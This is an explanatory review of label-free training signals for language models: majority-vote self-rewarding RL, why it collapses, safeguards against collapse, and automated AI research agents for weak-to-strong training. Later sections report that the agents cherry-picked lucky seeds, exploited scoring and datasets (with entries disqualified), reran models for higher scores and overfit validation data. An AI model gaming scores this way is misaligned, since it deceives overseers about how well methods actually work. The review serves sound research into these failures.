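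Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score the quality of a language model's responses, and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. But they think the errors probably depend on true quality, and the reassuring result assumes that they don't. Label-free accuracy estimates can have extreme errors. For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, seed disagreement was 46 points below the true error rate.

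### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce responses like those that earned a high reward. For maths problems, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) replaces the correct answer with the model's own majority vote. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 otherwise. Training therefore rewards self-consistency, which is otherwise used to estimate confidence.

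The team trained models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on graduate-level science questions. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others, so the model had not just memorised answers.

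A trained model can be more accurate than a majority vote over the original model's answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), single answers from a trained 7-billion-parameter model were right 68.1% of the time on competition problems, while a majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original model was right 50.8% of the time. The training therefore did more than teach the model to always give the original model's most common answer.

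The reward can be useful even when many of the labels are wrong, because wrong answers vary. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right on only 37% of problems, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 7, and ten solutions give 4 three times, 7 once and six other answers once each. The label is then 4, so the three solutions that give 4 are rewarded and the one that gives 7 is not. Those four rewards are wrong, but the other six solutions correctly earn nothing. Zuo and colleagues call a correct reward from a wrong label a "lucky hit". Lucky hits can't happen on two-class tasks like those of Burns and colleagues, where a wrong majority makes every reward for that question wrong.

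### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a similar reward on three collections of maths problems and tested it on separate competition problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the collections, its best accuracy matched that of training with correct answers. On DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,000 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model ended up writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all the solutions agree.

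He and colleagues examined this pattern by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with eight solutions per problem. On three competition benchmarks, training on the majority vote at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark accuracy fell. Changing the training settings affected when this happened, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

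Confidence rewards fail in other ways. Rewarding a response's total probability favours short responses. If a model gives each word a probability of 95%, a 10-word response has a probability of 60% and a 100-word response 0.6%. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. A third reward, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each word are from giving every possible word the same probability. It degraded slowly in He and colleagues' experiments, but Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that it led to collapse in every setting they tried.

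A collapsed model may still be able to solve problems. In an example from *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on its own majority vote reasoned correctly through a problem and then gave "0" as its final answer.

### Why the reward rises while accuracy falls

Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. He and colleagues show that if training maximized the reward fully in each round, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous version of the model, the new probability would be

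p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β at 1, a probability of 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most frequent answer towards 100%.

To test this, He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, its answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it.

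This derivation considers one problem at a time and assumes that its most common answer never changes. It can't explain how trained models outperform their original majority vote, because that requires training on some problems to change the answers to others. He et al. trained the model on six problems, one at a time, for which its most confident response was usually wrong, and its answers to two unrelated problems changed from wrong to right.

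### Models and datasets that resist collapse

The number of training problems strongly affects whether training collapses. In runs that all lasted 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved results on other benchmarks even when nearly all the initial majority votes were wrong. These results help explain the success of Zuo and colleagues, whose benchmarks were mostly small.

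Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size with a simplified model. Training pushes the model towards its favourite answer on each problem, but it also strengthens any preference that all the problems share, such as a slight bias towards answering "0". With more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and stays undecided for longer, which gives the shared preference more time to take over. Collapse begins at about

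ln(1/δ) / (λ²·G)

problems, where δ is the initial size of the shared bias and λ is its influence on each answer. G falls as the model's initial confidence rises. Doubling λ therefore cuts the number to roughly a quarter. In the version with two possible answers and three votes per problem, a model that starts out giving its favourite answers more than 79% of the time never collapses. In a small neural network, removing the shared influence prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse, though the theory underestimated how often collapse would occur.

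High initial confidence helps only if it goes with correct answers, which depends on earlier training. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting improved only Qwen models that had extra training on mathematics. A small Llama model failed at first but improved after the team trained it on written-out reasoning, and improved more if it had also been trained on a large amount of mathematical text. Training it on solutions without the reasoning did not help. Whether a model's reasoning supported its final answers predicted success, but the variety of its responses did not.

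A larger student is not necessarily safer to train on its own votes. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models generally reached higher accuracy, but in experiments by He and colleagues, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters collapsed sooner than one with 1.7 billion.

He et al. propose predicting how much a model would gain from training on correct answers from a short run of majority-vote training. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training runs. They describe the test as label-free, but detecting collapse requires labels because they define it as the point where fewer than 1% of rewards match those based on correct answers. Counting how often a model gives the same answer to different problems would reveal a complete collapse without labels, but could miss the earlier decline in accuracy.

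### Safeguards when choosing a model

A researcher could choose a student with one estimator and estimate its accuracy with another. If the two estimators' errors are independent, the second estimate is right on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the same spread, the second estimate is too high by half as much as the first, or about 1.8 points in the example with 100 students. Seed disagreement and confidence would make a poor pair, because learning the supervisor's systematic mistakes can make a student look better on both.

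Choosing a student on half of the unlabeled inputs and grading it on the other half removes the error from sampling luck but not the bias in the estimator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a straight line fitted to past results predicts the best outcome for a treatment that achieves nothing. The overestimate can be arbitrarily large even when the researcher splits the data.

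Combining estimators also works best when their errors are independent. Averaging two such estimators, each with a 2-point error, would raise the winner's true lead among 100 students from 3.5 to 4.1 points and reduce the overestimate from 3.5 to 2.0. If both estimators raise scores for imitation by the same amount, averaging them leaves that error unchanged.

Limiting the number of candidates reduces the overestimate, but whether it leads to a better student depends on the kind of error. In the earlier table, cutting the list from 100 students to 10 lowers the selected student's true accuracy by 1.3 points when errors are random and raises it by 1.4 points when the score is agreement. Extra random seeds also count as candidates, which matters for the automated researchers in the next section, who cherry-picked seeds.

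Checking the winner on correct labels works for both kinds of error, as long as the labels are a random sample of the task and played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a student with 80% accuracy, 64 labels give a standard error of 5 points, and 400 labels give 2 points. These sample sizes are enough to detect a collapse, but not to separate closely matched training methods.

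A less biased estimate also doesn't guarantee a better choice. Hu and Tang chose a rewrite using half of the questions and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than keeping whichever rewrite scored highest across the full set of questions.

### Safeguards during training

He and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its original version delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Using more votes per problem made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but remained stable throughout the first pass with 8 or fewer.

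More votes reduce random variation but not bias. If a model gives the right answer to a two-choice question 40% of the time, a majority vote over 5 answers is wrong 68% of the time, and a majority vote over 101 answers is wrong 98% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these two sources of error in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* and show that the random part shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. Their training method, which updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They don't try to correct the bias, because in general nobody can identify it without outside information.

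Stopping early works well if some labels are available. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their correct answers to decide when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets was then close to its peak. The majority-vote reward can't replace these labels, because it keeps rising after accuracy has started to fall. A sudden increase in the model's distance from its original version coincided with the decline and can be measured without labels, but it appears only once the decline has begun.

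Two of their other safeguards need no labels. One uses the original model's majority votes as fixed training targets, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing them. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was about as high as before. The other trains only on the third of the problems where the original votes agreed most. This prevented collapse over three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to training on all the problems using the correct answers. However, this filter would keep any mistakes that a weak-to-strong student has learned and repeats consistently.

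Ordinary weak-to-strong training also uses fixed labels, so a student can't raise its score by changing them. The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues partly removes this protection, because up to 75% of the training target comes from the student's own current answer. But it also counts half of the examples in each batch as "yes", which should prevent the student from giving the same answer to everything.

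Rewards can also combine several signals. *Co-rewarding* rewards a model for giving the same answer to a reworded question. Training was more stable than with three other self-rewarding methods, all of which collapsed on two datasets. A model that makes the same mistake on both versions of a question would still earn the reward. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports that a bonus for rare answers prevents collapse when added before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, but not when added afterwards. In Ding's network, a bonus for varied answers across problems stopped the model from always giving the same answer but did not preserve its accuracy.

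Evidence from outside the model is more promising. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to check answers before the vote, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. He et al. tried a task where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, so checking an answer is much easier than finding one. They rewarded the model according to its own check of each answer. The model learned to exploit the checks at first, but they became more accurate again after about 200 steps, and its true performance kept improving. Many of the tasks that weak-to-strong training is meant to model have no such easy check.

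Labeling a modest number of examples can help if researchers choose them well. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first used ground truth to remove every wrong majority vote from the training data, and this alone stabilised training. They then developed a method that needs labels for only 20% of the examples, chosen by predicting which votes are wrong and which corrections would change the training most. Models trained this way consistently outperformed those trained on majority votes alone and came much closer to those trained entirely on correct answers. In the team's preliminary tests, labeling a limited number of randomly chosen examples did not prevent collapse.

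## How Anthropic's automated researchers used label-free signals

A label-free signal can help train a student even if it would be a poor guide for choosing between students. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a student on weak labels. Several of the best methods the agents found use confidence, consistency and agreement in place of correct labels. But the agents used scores based on ground truth to learn which methods worked.

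### The agents and their tasks

The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in separate sandboxes and shared findings and code. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion.

The three tasks, each with two classes, were deciding which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and whether a program was correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task, where shortcuts were harder to find, and the team held out the other two to test whether the methods transferred.

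For a human baseline, two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing answers from the student without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, who had more working time and were free to invent new methods.

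Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, though not the one that reached 0.97.

| PGR | What the method does |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Favours weak labels that a probe agrees with, then tunes the student to give confident and consistent answers |
| 0.78 | Estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, and corrects the labels |
| 0.75 | Trains on the half of the weak labels that best fit the student's representation |
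| 0.68 | Trains first on the half of the labels where the supervisor is most confident, then on all of them |
| 0.62 | Moves labels towards 50% on the examples where the student's loss fell least in a trial run |

### Confident answers that reverse

The 0.93 method starts with contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe on the student's activations to give consistent and confident answers. The probe can separate the answers into two groups but can't determine which group is right, so the method chooses the assignment that matches the weak labels more than half the time.

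It then resamples the training data using a weight for each example. The weight is the higher of the probe's and the supervisor's confidences if they agree, and a small fraction of the lower one if they disagree.

Keeping only the labels that the supervisor and the probe agree on can improve the training labels even when the two share errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of pairs and the probe on 80%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of pairs, and 90% of those labels are right. If they are both wrong on 15% of pairs, they agree on 80%, and 81% of those labels are right, which is still much better than the supervisor's original 70%.

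The student trains on the resampled data for one pass, seeing each pair of replies in both orders. The next step uses no labels at all. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and q the probability it gives to the first reply after the two have swapped places. The method tries to maximize

score = average of (1 − |p + q − 1|) · |2p − 1|

The first factor is 1 when swapping the replies exactly reverses the student's probabilities, so that p and q add to 1. The second is 1 when the student is certain. To raise the score, the method picks a small random change to some of the student's weights. It measures the score on 200 unlabeled training pairs with the change added and again with it subtracted, then moves the weights in the better direction. After many steps, it combines the predictions of 16 students trained with different seeds, leaving out the most extreme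 predictions.

The table gives the score for one pair, where the first reply is short and correct and the second is long and wrong.

| Student's preference | p | q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct reply | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| The longer reply | 5% | 95% | 0.90 |
| Whichever reply comes first | 95% | 95% | 0.09 |
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |

A model that gives the same answer to everything, the collapse described in the previous section, gets no credit under this score because its answer doesn't reverse when the replies swap places. But a preference for longer replies scores as well as a preference for correct ones. So does any preference based on comparing one property of the two replies, such as the number of headings, because swapping the replies always reverses the comparison. Even a student that got every answer wrong could have a perfect score, since replacing p with 1 − p and q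 with 1 − q leaves both factors unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for contrast-consistent search.

In this task, a model could realistically come to prefer longer answers. Part of the chat test came from RM-Bench, a benchmark whose answers come in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In its hard pairs, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a model that relies on length or formatting does well on the easy pairs and poorly on the hard ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested nearly 40 reward models and found that even the best at the time struggled to beat chance when style was misleading.

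A PGR of 0.93 on a test with such pairs suggests that the student did not rely heavily on length. This may be due to its starting point rather than the score. Before the tuning began, the student had already learned from weak labels that were probably mostly right, and small changes that made its answers more confident and consistent may have left most of those answers the same. Wen and colleagues give no PGR for the method without the tuning step, so we can't tell how much the score contributed.

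### Correcting and filtering weak labels

The 0.78 method treats the correct answer as unknown and estimates how often the supervisor gets it wrong, as Dawid and Skene did for medical observers. It differs in letting the supervisor's error rate vary from one example to the next. It works in four steps:

1. Ask the student's base model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders, and record how strongly it prefers one.
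2. Describe each example by the supervisor's confidence, the base model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Fit a model that predicts the supervisor's error rate from these features, choosing the version that makes the observed weak labels most likely.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the weak label with the base model's preference, which gives a probability that each reply is better.

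The student trains on these probabilities. The method then replaces the base model's preferences with the student's predictions and re-estimates the error rates and labels, and it does this twice.

Suppose the base model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B. If the supervisor is right on 70% of similar examples, Bayes' rule gives A a 63% chance. If it is right on only 55%, A's chance is 77%, close to the base model's 80% estimate. The method can therefore overrule a supervisor that seems unreliable. But if the base model gives B an 80% chance and a 70%-accurate supervisor also picks B, the probability of B rises to 90%, even if both are making the same mistake. Without correct labels, the fitted error rates can't reliably prevent this.

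The 0.75 method decides which weak labels to keep without changing any of them. It gives a label a high score if a simple classifier can predict it from the student's representation of the example, and if examples with similar representations have the same label. It also favours examples with many close neighbours, and labels in which the supervisor has moderate confidence (around 89%). The student trains on the highest-scoring half, with equal numbers from each class.

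This filter should remove many random errors, since a randomly flipped label usually differs from those around it. Systematic errors are more likely to survive. If the supervisor always prefers the longer reply and the student's representation includes length, the resulting wrong labels will be easy to predict and will match their neighbours. Students in Burns and colleagues' experiments already did much the same without a filter, so this method may mostly strengthen an existing tendency.

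### Choosing methods with hidden labels

The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could ask the remote server for the PGR of their predictions as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was therefore essentially a validation set.

Ground truth could therefore affect every decision the agents made between submissions, such as whether to keep a probe, how much to discount disputed labels and how many students to combine. The agents also needed a measure of success to identify components that made no difference, which they usually removed. Someone with only weak labels could run the finished 0.93 method, but would have had no comparable way to discover that it was better than the 0.62 method. The study is good evidence that label-free signals can help train an accurate student, but it did not test whether they can identify the best training method.

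Researchers could use the data from such a search for that test. They could calculate the swap score for every student the agents submitted and compare the ranking by swap score with the ranking by PGR. A strong match among students trained in different ways would be much better evidence of rank fidelity than the success of one method that uses the score.

The agents also selected lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained students with many seeds, kept the student with the best PGR, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This inflates the selected student's score and lets the hidden labels influence training, because they determine which student teaches the next one.

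Suppose the supervisor's accuracy and the strong ceiling are 20 points apart, so that one point of accuracy equals 0.05 PGR. If measured accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of 16 seeds once will add about 1.8 points to the average accuracy, or 0.09 PGR. That is far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it is three times the difference between the methods with PGRs of 0.78 and 0.75.

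The agents exploited the scoring and the datasets in other ways, and Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected this. Limiting submissions prevented such exploits only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### Transfer to other tasks and a production model

Using ground truth to choose a method is fine if the method then works on tasks without it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes this as a long-term aim, in which methods found on tasks with a clear score could help train agents to judge research that is much harder to score. The value of the agents' methods therefore depends heavily on whether they transfer to such tasks.

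Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and code, changing only the hyperparameters. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. The team attributes this to the method's reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code. A label-free signal can help on one task and hurt on another, and the team needed ground truth to tell which had happened.

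On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions, so testing on harder questions of the same kind would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues recommend using several kinds of task during the search and testing the results on entirely new datasets.

The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. The best version gained 0.5 points on Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the model's knowledge well, because they had it choose A or B in a single word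 without reasoning first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also acknowledges that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to production-scale models.

### Later automated searches

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), separated the search from the final test more carefully. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers chose among the leading methods using another benchmark, which the agents never saw, and then tested the chosen method with automated audits that they had not used to select it.

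The top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Selecting lucky results remained the most common form of cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those reran the same model to try for a higher score. Chen and colleagues note that their best scores are too high because each is the maximum of about 150 noisy measurements. They did not study weak supervision, and their agents still depended on benchmark scores.

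No follow-up seems to have repeated the weak-to-strong search with a label-free score in place of PGR, but there is some evidence on how agents do without a reliable score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged that both results should clearly be rejected. Other AI systems had given the agents many critical reviews, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, but the outcome contrasts sharply with that of the search guided by PGR. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing possible training signals on research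 problems that people have already solved but that are too recent for the agents to know about.

Agents that do have a score can overfit to it. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), research agents were told to maximize a validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, their results were more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. The paper also tests a possible safeguard, in which a fresh agent must reproduce the result using only a short description and the training data. For weak-to-strong methods, this would help distinguish a good idea from a lucky training run.

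A search for better estimators can fail in the same way. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on only 32. The agent could test its ideas on six models as often as it liked, and over 34 attempts it cut the prediction error on those models from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. An agent that tuned a label-free estimator on a few students with known accuracy could likewise fit those students closely without improving its estimate for a new one.
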